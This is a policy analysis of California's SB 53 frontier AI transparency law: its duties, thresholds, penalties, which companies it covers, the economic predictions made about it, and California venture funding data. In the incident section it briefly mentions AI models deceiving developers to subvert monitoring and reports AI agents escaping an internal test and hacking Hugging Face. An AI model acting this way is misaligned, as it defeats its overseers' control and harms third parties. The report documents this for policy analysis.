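# AI Investment and Developer Behavior in California after SB 53

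## What does SB 53 require, and of whom?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train such models must publish basic facts about each one and report serious incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. No other US state had a law of this kind at the time.

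California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's office (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Opponents of SB 53, and of a stricter bill that preceded it, warned that regulation would drive investment, startups and companies out of the state. How much the law could have done so depends first on whom it covers and what it requires of them.

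### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm before training a model, to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

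Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

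The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025 as a much smaller bill to protect whistleblowers, according to a legal commentary in the Open Legal Blog Archive. On 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that added the working group's recommendations. The expanded draft was much stricter than the eventual law. It required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, set a revenue threshold of $100 million for the heavier duties, and let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer. By early September, Wiener had dropped the audits and the Attorney General's power, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

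### Duties of frontier developers

SB 53's requirements depend on two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute.

A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a "frontier developer." A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

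Every frontier developer has these duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A system card, the technical document that developers usually issue with a model, will do if it contains these items.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).
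- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It may not gag or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues.

A large frontier developer must do more:

- It must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to address ten subjects, among them the capability thresholds the company uses, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review it yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
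- Its transparency reports must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These stay confidential.
- It must give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

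The strongest requirement is that developers comply with their frameworks, but each company largely decides what its framework contains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer with a vague framework can therefore comply more easily than one with precise promises. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

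### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

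A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

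The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

In practice, very little meets this definition. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that only the deception category could apply, since the other three require actual harm of kinds that had not occurred. They also doubted that the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk," as the deception category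 requires. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Cal OES is to produce anonymized yearly summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027, but because so few incidents qualify, a short list would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest company in this tier, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, though penalties for several violations could add up.

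The penalty clause does not mention frontier developers below the revenue line, so the state cannot fine them under it for breaching their lighter duties. Employees can still sue developers above or below that line for retaliation, and a judge can award the employees attorney's fees.

Some widely read summaries of SB 53 describe provisions that did not survive into the law. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* states that fines can reach $10 million and that the Attorney General adjusts the definition of a large developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contractors among the protected whistleblowers, although the legislature had removed them. Anyone who used these summaries to estimate the law's financial effect would have overestimated it somewhat.

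### Which companies does the law cover?

SB 53 creates no public register of covered developers, and most companies do not disclose how much computing they use, so outsiders have had to estimate which companies the law covers, and their answers differ widely. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also puts the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, with no existing model reaching it. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. The United States Studies Centre counted three models above the threshold, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

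Epoch AI's estimates, which run to about the middle of 2025, indicate that when Newsom signed the law, one company was almost certainly over the threshold and several others were over it or close. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 well over the threshold, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and rates that estimate as one of its more precise. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but this is speculative, with a plausible range that extends down to half the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25, fell short by a factor of about two. Epoch had no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

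More have surely crossed the threshold since, because it is fixed while training runs keep growing, and a company comes under the law as soon as it starts a large enough run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. This forecast is much more consistent with the Brookings range than with a count of zero or one.

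A reasonable working list of large frontier developers for 2026 has six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All six exceed the revenue threshold (xAI's total includes the revenue of the social network X, with which it merged in 2025). The evidence that they meet the computing threshold is strongest for xAI. It is good for Anthropic, and also for OpenAI, whose case is supported by Cal OES having assessed the Hugging Face hack against the law's definition of an incident. For Google and Meta, the evidence is mostly the computing resources they are known to have. Microsoft is the least certain, because none of its own models is among the 33 that Epoch had found above even 10^25 operations.

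The list of covered companies could change, because the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover as an open design question.

For the debate about investment, the most important point is that SB 53 appears not to cover ordinary startups. Neither Brookings nor the United States Studies Centre names any startup with revenue below $500 million among the companies covered. The law's duties depend on how much computing a developer has itself used or intends to use, so on a plain reading, a young company that builds a product on another firm's model, or fine-tunes one with little computing, has no duties under it. Industry groups asked for clearer language about such downstream developers.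 Any effect on ordinary startups would have to be indirect. For example, investors or customers might come to expect similar paperwork from everyone, which Brookings reports is a worry among some venture capitalists.

### Does coverage depend on where a company is based?

SB 53 covers developers based outside California. It defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a large enough model, and deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Neither definition in AGORA's copy of the law refers to California, and no other clause exempts a company because its headquarters, staff or data centers are elsewhere.

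SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that state AI laws could place unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce, according to the United States Studies Centre. A California court also needs some connection between a company and the state before it can hear a case, but a developer that sells its models to Californians would very likely have one whether its head office was in San Francisco or Austin. To escape the law, the developer would probably have to leave the California market, which is far more expensive than moving an office. Leaving would not free it from similar rules, because New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident.

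### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

Many of the best-known predictions about California date from 2024 and concern SB 1047. SB 1047 and SB 53 share a compute threshold, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but they differ sharply in most other respects. The comparison below draws on accounts by the Assembly committee, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie singled out the new liability as a significant legal risk for AI companies.

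| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol and cybersecurity safeguards | No separate requirement |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban; transparency report at release |
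| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Oversight | New board with power to make rules | No new board; yearly advice to the legislature |
| Computing clusters | Operators must vet customers who might train a covered model | No requirement |
| Liability for harm | New statutory liability for "critical harms" | None |
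| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state rule a release unlawful because the model was too dangerous. SB 53 allows a developer to release any model, provided it makes the required disclosures and, if it is a large developer, follows its own framework.

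Some of the missing provisions may yet return. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also lists two newer laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. Investors looking at California in late 2026 therefore had reason to consider the chance of a stricter law as well as the fairly light one in force.

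## What harms were predicted?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can test claims about what it would have done. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, was still making one in a 2026 post on Garry's List, which said the bill "would have chilled AI development." The 2024 warnings matter mainly because several of the same organizations made similar ones in 2025 about SB 53, which did take effect.

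### Predictions about SB 1047

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) made the most detailed case against the bill. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August 2024 that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment." He said it could be "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California." He was writing about an earlier draft, which required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury.

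Ramaswamy cited as precedents Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla, which announced in 2020 and 2021 that they would move their headquarters to Texas, and Apple and Meta, which held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Technology companies were therefore leaving before California had any frontier AI law, so a departure after SB 53 is weak evidence against the law unless something connects the two. Apple and Meta withheld products rather than relocating, which is a different kind of harm.

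A bolder forecast came in an interview with Anjney Midha that a16z published: most startups would "simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries." OpenAI told Wiener in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere." Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, sent the letter on 21 August 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*.

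Eight Democrats in California's congressional delegation also urged Newsom to veto the bill, a move that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called rare. They argued that the bill could hurt the state's economy and innovation, according to Omaar's *Policy Highlight, Week of August 5, 2024* (2024). The House Science Committee Democrats date the letter to 15 August 2024 and list its signers as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, J. Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Roll Call (2024) reported that Lofgren also told Newsom the bill offered "very little public safety benefit." In a separate letter to Wiener, she warned that California could become as unattractive to AI innovators as Europe, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*.

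Trade groups were blunter. In August 2024, eight organizations, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, wrote in a letter published by NetChoice (2024) that the bill would "do nothing to advance California's lead in AI and everything to undercut it." On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to "untenable liability risks" and to "industry-killing" rules that would have made computing providers vet their customers. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, expected the burdens on open-source developers to limit startups' access to advanced models.

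Much of this criticism was about provisions that SB 53 lacks, such as the shutdown requirement, the new liability and the customer checks, so a fair test of SB 53 has to start from predictions about that bill specifically.

### Predictions about SB 53

SB 53's opponents were mostly trade associations, and they wrote most of their warnings in July and August 2025, while the text was still changing.

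Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, came closest to repeating the 2024 forecasts. In a letter on the 8 July draft, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it argued that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" would create uncertainty that "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad." It added that detailed safety protocols would burden startups with heavy administrative work, and that compulsory transparency reports might discourage responsible companies from operating in California. The concern about startups had some basis at the time, because the draft had no revenue threshold, so a young company that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as Google. But Chamber of Progress also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July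 draft of SB 53.

Lawmakers then added a revenue threshold and later raised it to $500 million. Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill throughout, but its forecast is less clear, and its chief executive's comments after the signing would be difficult to score as a prediction. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that the executive, Ahmad Thomas, spoke of strengthening California's role as "the epicenter of innovation" and of working with the governor and legislators.

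CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet took an "oppose unless amended" position on the bill. In July they warned of "substantial compliance costs" for developers who had to anticipate what other people might do with their models. By September they were commenting on nearly final text, in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted much of. They acknowledged improvements but objected to quarterly reports on internal use, a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and the lack of a grace period for correcting mistakes. They also warned of a chill on innovation unless the bill made clear that developers had no duties for models that unrelated parties had substantially modified. The reprinted passages contain no forecast that companies would leave California.

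The coalition also complained that the bill left out small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Chamber of Progress had complained that the bill would burden small firms. Lawmakers could not fully satisfy both groups, and the revenue threshold brought the bill closer to what Chamber of Progress wanted.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Newsom on 12 August that SB 53 would "drive innovation out of California." It tied this forecast to a requirement for independent audits that legislators had just added. They removed the requirement within weeks, so the forecast doesn't apply to the law in force.

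The best-known warning came from OpenAI. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not name SB 53. Lehane warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" that would leave the state "lagging behind other states or even countries." He also urged the state to spare startups "a liability regime that pushes them out of California," although SB 53 creates no general liability for harm. He mainly asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI stood to benefit immediately, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal Center for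 AI Standards and Innovation.

The final law gave Lehane part of what he wanted by allowing Cal OES to designate federal rules as an acceptable substitute if they are at least as strict. OpenAI then said it was pleased with this "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government." By August 2026 it was asking California for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

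The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz took a softer position than it had in 2024. After the signing, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, conceded that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups, but said that regulating how companies develop AI "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players." In the remarks Lima-Strong quotes, McCune did not repeat the firm's 2024 forecasts of lost investment and departing companies.

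### What supporters expected

Supporters mostly predicted that nothing bad would happen. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he said California had shown that it could protect communities while "the growing AI industry continues to thrive," according to his office. Wiener wrote that the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success." He had been just as confident about SB 1047, saying in a letter that Ramaswamy quoted back to him that San Francisco and Silicon Valley were "a big thing, and that's not going to change."

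In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom attributed California's lead in AI partly to its research and education institutions and its workforce (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). If that is right, a modest increase in paperwork should cause few companies to leave, because they couldn't easily take the universities and engineers with them to Texas.

The governor's working group expected disclosure to improve competition. It reasoned that if companies published their safety measures and others verified them, those that fell short would attract scrutiny, so rivals would compete to be safer. Companies might also face less legal risk because they could show that they had followed good practice. The group's argument depended partly on outside verification, which SB 53 does not require.

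Anthropic, the only large developer among the bill's registered supporters, similarly told legislators that without SB 53, competitive pressure could give developers "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." It also expected low costs because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, promised "no burden on smaller companies." That slightly overstates the final law, which still places some duties, though lighter ones, on frontier developers with little revenue.

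Some supporters expected faster progress. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Darius Emrani, who runs a company that serves builders of AI agents, cited self-driving cars as an example and said that transparency could "accelerate the safe deployment of AI agents."

### How would the law cause harm?

Opponents described or implied five ways SB 53 could cause economic harm. Only some of these could affect an ordinary startup that the law exempts.

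The simplest predicted harm is the cost of compliance. A developer has to assess its models, write the required documents and pay lawyers to check them. Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A hypothetical cost of $2 million a year would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 20% for a startup with $10 million. Ramaswamy made this argument about SB 1047, saying that large firms have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by giving startups no duties unless they train a frontier model. Exempt startups would face added costs only if their suppliers raised prices, or if customers and investors began to demand similar documents from them.

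SB 53 could delay a model's release because a large frontier developer must publish its transparency report no later than release day, and a slow assessment or legal review could hold that up. Sales would then start later, and competitors elsewhere might get ahead. Lehane's comparison with CEQA, which critics blame for slow homebuilding, raises this fear, but the comparison is poor. CEQA makes public agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and opponents can sue over the study. SB 53 has no approval step, and only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. If a release were delayed, startups that build on the model would have to wait, as would their competitors in other states unless the developer withheld the model only from California.

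Third, legal uncertainty could lower valuations. If a law is vague, investors cannot tell what it will cost a company. They subtract an allowance for fines and lawsuits from expected profits, or demand a higher return for the risk. They then pay less for a share of the company, and some deals are no longer worth making. Ramaswamy wrote that unclear terms would have a "chilling effect," but did not explain how they would affect valuations.

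The size of this effect depends on the worst plausible outcome. Under the draft of SB 1047 that Ramaswamy criticized, a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model that might account for most of the company's value. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer worth $10 billion paid that fine ten times a year forever, the fines would have a present value of $100 million at a 10% discount rate, or 1% of the company's value. Litigation and damage to its reputation could add to that, but fines alone seem unlikely to deter an investor. A startup with no duties under the law faces almost none of this uncertainty.

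SB 53 would most plausibly affect exempt startups by making investors fear stricter rules later. Venture investors often hold a stake for many years, so they care about future laws as well as present ones. According to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they saw it as a first step toward stricter rules. Companies can also come under the law without any new vote as their models grow past its computing threshold. Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a startup whose largest model used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, would cross it in a little over three years, though the heavier duties would not apply until its revenue passed $500 million. SB 53 may instead have reassured some investors by replacing the threat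 of another SB 1047 with a known and fairly light law.

The last route to harm is conflict between state laws. If each state writes its own rules, a developer that sells nationally must comply with all of them, and each difference adds to the cost. For example, the version of New York's RAISE Act that awaited the governor's decision in September 2025 required incident reports within 72 hours, while SB 53 allowed 15 days. OpenAI (2025) warned that such a patchwork "could slow innovation without improving safety." The American Innovators Network's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) predicted that 50 separate regimes would hurt small technology companies. Startups exempt from SB 53 would be at risk only if other states omitted California's exemptions. Even then, a startup in Austin that sells nationally would face the same rules as one in San Francisco,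 so the conflict would harm American AI companies generally and give them no reason to leave California.

The wider prediction that developers would leave California has the same problem. Ramaswamy argued that developers could avoid SB 1047 by moving out of state, because he thought California could not regulate their conduct elsewhere. SB 53 applies to developers wherever they are based, so moving an office does little to avoid it. A company might still leave because it saw the state as hostile or expected later laws that depended more on location. But it would then be reacting to California's general reputation, which taxes and housing costs also affect.

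### Which predictions can be tested?

Ramaswamy estimated that the number of models covered by SB 1047 would at least triple within a year, but almost none of the other forecasts included a number or a date. The table gives a reasonable reading of what five of the forecasts imply.

California's share of US investment and new companies is a better measure than the state's own totals, because an AI boom raises totals everywhere. Deal value (the dollars invested) and deal count (the number of rounds) both matter, because a few megadeals (rounds of $100 million or more) can hide a decline among smaller companies. The number of first financings (companies' first venture rounds) is a rough measure of company formation.

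| Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less venture money | California's share of US AI deal value and deal count falls after September 2025, including when megadeals are left out | Its shares hold steady or rise |
| Fewer new companies | California's share of first financings for AI companies falls | Its share holds steady or rises |
| Departures | AI companies move headquarters or research teams out of state and cite AI law, or withhold models from Californians | Moves continue at the earlier rate, or companies give other reasons |
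| Slower releases | Covered developers release frontier models less often and blame compliance | Releases keep their pace or speed up |
| Empty paperwork | Companies publish generic lists of risks, with no commitments that outsiders can check | Companies publish specific thresholds and change decisions because of them |

People on both sides of the debate predicted empty paperwork. Ramaswamy expected lawyers to advise companies to list every conceivable risk in SB 1047's certifications, "diluting their informational value," and cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. The argument also applies to SB 53's reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but said there was still a need for "actual transparency" and stronger outside evaluation,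 and that he considered the penalties relatively weak.

Other claims are too vague to test. Chamber of Progress said that SB 53 would "chill" activity, according to the privacy association IAPP, and McCune said that it risked "slowing innovation," but neither said how to measure this. Lehane warned about California "lagging" but did not say by what ranking or by when. McCune's prediction about entrenching the biggest players is more concrete, but a few companies dominated frontier AI before the law, so their continued dominance would be weak evidence for it.

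Supporters' claims are also hard to test. An industry can "thrive" while growing more slowly than it otherwise would have, so a boom in California would fit Newsom's prediction even if SB 53 had slowed growth slightly. Anthropic's claim that developers might have cut back their disclosures without SB 53 can't be checked directly because the bill passed. The Secure AI Project's promise is easier to check because a single small company with substantial compliance costs would disprove it.

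## Did AI venture funding in California fall?

AI venture funding in California did not fall. California companies raised more venture money in the first eight months of 2026 than in any earlier full year, and their share of US venture dollars rose well above its level before Newsom signed SB 53. But most of the increase went to a handful of AI developers, so the number of deals is a better measure of funding for ordinary startups. The Bay Area's share of US deals was about one percentage point lower in the spring of 2026 than before the law.

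### What the figures measure

Megadeals (rounds of $100 million or more) dominate any venture total measured in dollars. A $65 billion round counts as one deal but adds as much to deal value as 65,000 rounds of $1 million. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade group, publishes the standard US figures with the data firm PitchBook. In its yearbook, NVCA (2026) counted 487 megadeals in 2025, which made up 3.2% of the year's deals and 67% of its deal value.

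Recent figures keep changing because many deals become known only months after they close. PitchBook includes an estimate of the missing deals and later corrects it. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) gave an estimated 17,021 US deals for 2025, and three months later the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) gave 16,348. A difference of a point or two between periods may disappear in the next edition.

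These statistics also define AI broadly, so they cover much more than funding for companies that train large models. PitchBook counts the payments company Stripe, the corporate card company Ramp and the payroll company Rippling as AI companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### California's share before the law

Axios (2026) used the PitchBook and NVCA data to check complaints by prominent investors that high taxes and fiscal mismanagement would drive startups out of California. The state took 46.9% of US venture dollars in 2023, 54.2% in 2024 and 62% in 2025. Its share of deals was much steadier, at 29.1%, 31.7% and 31.5%. In 2015 it had 47.2% of the dollars and 32.5% of the deals. California therefore entered the SB 53 period with an unusually high share of dollars but a fairly normal share of deals.

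Those shares of PitchBook's national totals come to about $78 billion for California companies in 2023 and $117 billion in 2024. Companies in the other states raised about $88 billion and $99 billion. In 2025 California companies raised $191 billion and those in other states raised $129 billion, so California's gain did not come from a shrinking market elsewhere.

SB 53 was signed on 29 September 2025, so most of that year serves as a baseline, and the fourth quarter was the first after the signing. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports that PitchBook's initial count for that quarter showed more completed US deals than any quarter since early 2022. The figure is national, but California accounts for nearly a third of US deals, so a sudden retreat from the state would have made such a strong quarter less likely.

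### Why the 2025 share changed from 62% to 60%

In its yearbook, NVCA put California's 2025 total at $191.2 billion out of $320 billion, or 60%. Axios reported 62%, based on an earlier version of the same data.

The difference seems to come from a few very large deals. PitchBook first estimated the 2025 US total at roughly $339 billion, $18.8 billion below the 2021 record of about $358 billion. California's 62% share would be about $210 billion. In the yearbook, the US and California totals were each about $19 billion lower, so almost all of the correction was to the figures for California companies.

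Deal counts support the same conclusion. An online summary of the yearbook by NVCA (2026) lists 4,846 California deals out of 15,352, or 31.6%, almost exactly the share Axios had reported. If PitchBook had dropped hundreds of small California deals, that share would have changed too. More likely, it removed or reclassified one or two giant rounds, or counted only the part investors had already paid. Many of the largest rounds are paid in installments, so such corrections are common. The revision is therefore not evidence that investors withdrew from California after the law.

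### California's share in 2026

US companies raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any full year except 2021 and 2025. Five companies raised $195.6 billion of it. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed the rounds: $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI, $16 billion for the self-driving car company Waymo and $7 billion for the data company Databricks. Bay Area companies raised $221.1 billion, or 83% of the national total.

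By the end of June the US total had reached $412.7 billion, of which 86% went to AI companies. PitchBook and NVCA report quarterly figures by metropolitan region, not by state, but the Bay Area and Los Angeles together raised about $332 billion in those six months. California's share was therefore 80% or more, since that sum excludes San Diego, Sacramento and the state's smaller cities.

Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026), citing PitchBook data in The Wall Street Journal, put California's total for the year at about $366 billion by 20 August. This was nearly twice the state's previous annual record, it noted, and more than three times what the other 49 states had raised together, which means California raised more than 75% of the 50-state total.

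If money arrived at an even pace during the third quarter, US companies had raised about $470 billion in venture capital by 20 August, and California's share was about 78%. GovTech's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), a reprinted Los Angeles Times story, put the share at around 90%. That figure is too high because it implies a US total of about $407 billion, less than US companies had raised by the end of June. The reporter may have divided California's August total by the national total for June.

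| Period | US deal value | California's share of dollars | California's share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025, first count | about $339 billion | 62% | 31.5% |
| 2025, yearbook | $320 billion | 60% | 31.6% |
| January to June 2026 | $412.7 billion | at least 80% | at least 27% (April to June) |
| January to 20 August 2026 | about $470 billion (estimate) | about 78% (estimate) | no figure |

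Nationally, NVCA (2026) reported $98.4 billion across an estimated 5,012 deals in the third quarter, about a third less money than in the second. But the second-quarter total included $65 billion raised by Anthropic. Without that round, it would have been about $79 billion, less than the third quarter's.

NVCA's summary puts US venture funding through September at $515.8 billion, with 82.7% going to AI, but gives no state figures. California companies had already raised $366 billion by 20 August, so the state's share for the nine months must have been at least 71%.

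The latest monthly figures are also national. AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) put US venture funding in October at $20.83 billion, 25% less than in September but 71% more than in October 2025, the first full month after Newsom signed the law. Megadeals accounted for 68% of the October total.

### AI companies alone

Nearly all the state figures cover all industries combined, so growth in other industries, such as defense or biotechnology, could mask a fall in AI funding. The few figures for AI alone show no sign of such a fall.

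CryptoRank's *What’s Fueling California’s Record Run For Startup Funding?*, a copy of an article from the data firm Crunchbase, reports that California received 80% of AI funding and 63% of all US startup funding in 2025. A separate Crunchbase report is consistent with this. According to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026), AI companies in the Bay Area alone raised $126 billion in 2025, 76% of the $166 billion raised by all US AI companies. AI companies received 81% of all startup funding in the region.

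Those numbers also imply that Bay Area startups of all kinds raised about $156 billion. *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (Walker, 2026) reports nearly the same total using data from another firm, Dealroom, and finds that the next ten startup regions raised $118 billion combined. The concentration of money in the Bay Area is therefore not an artifact of PitchBook's methods.

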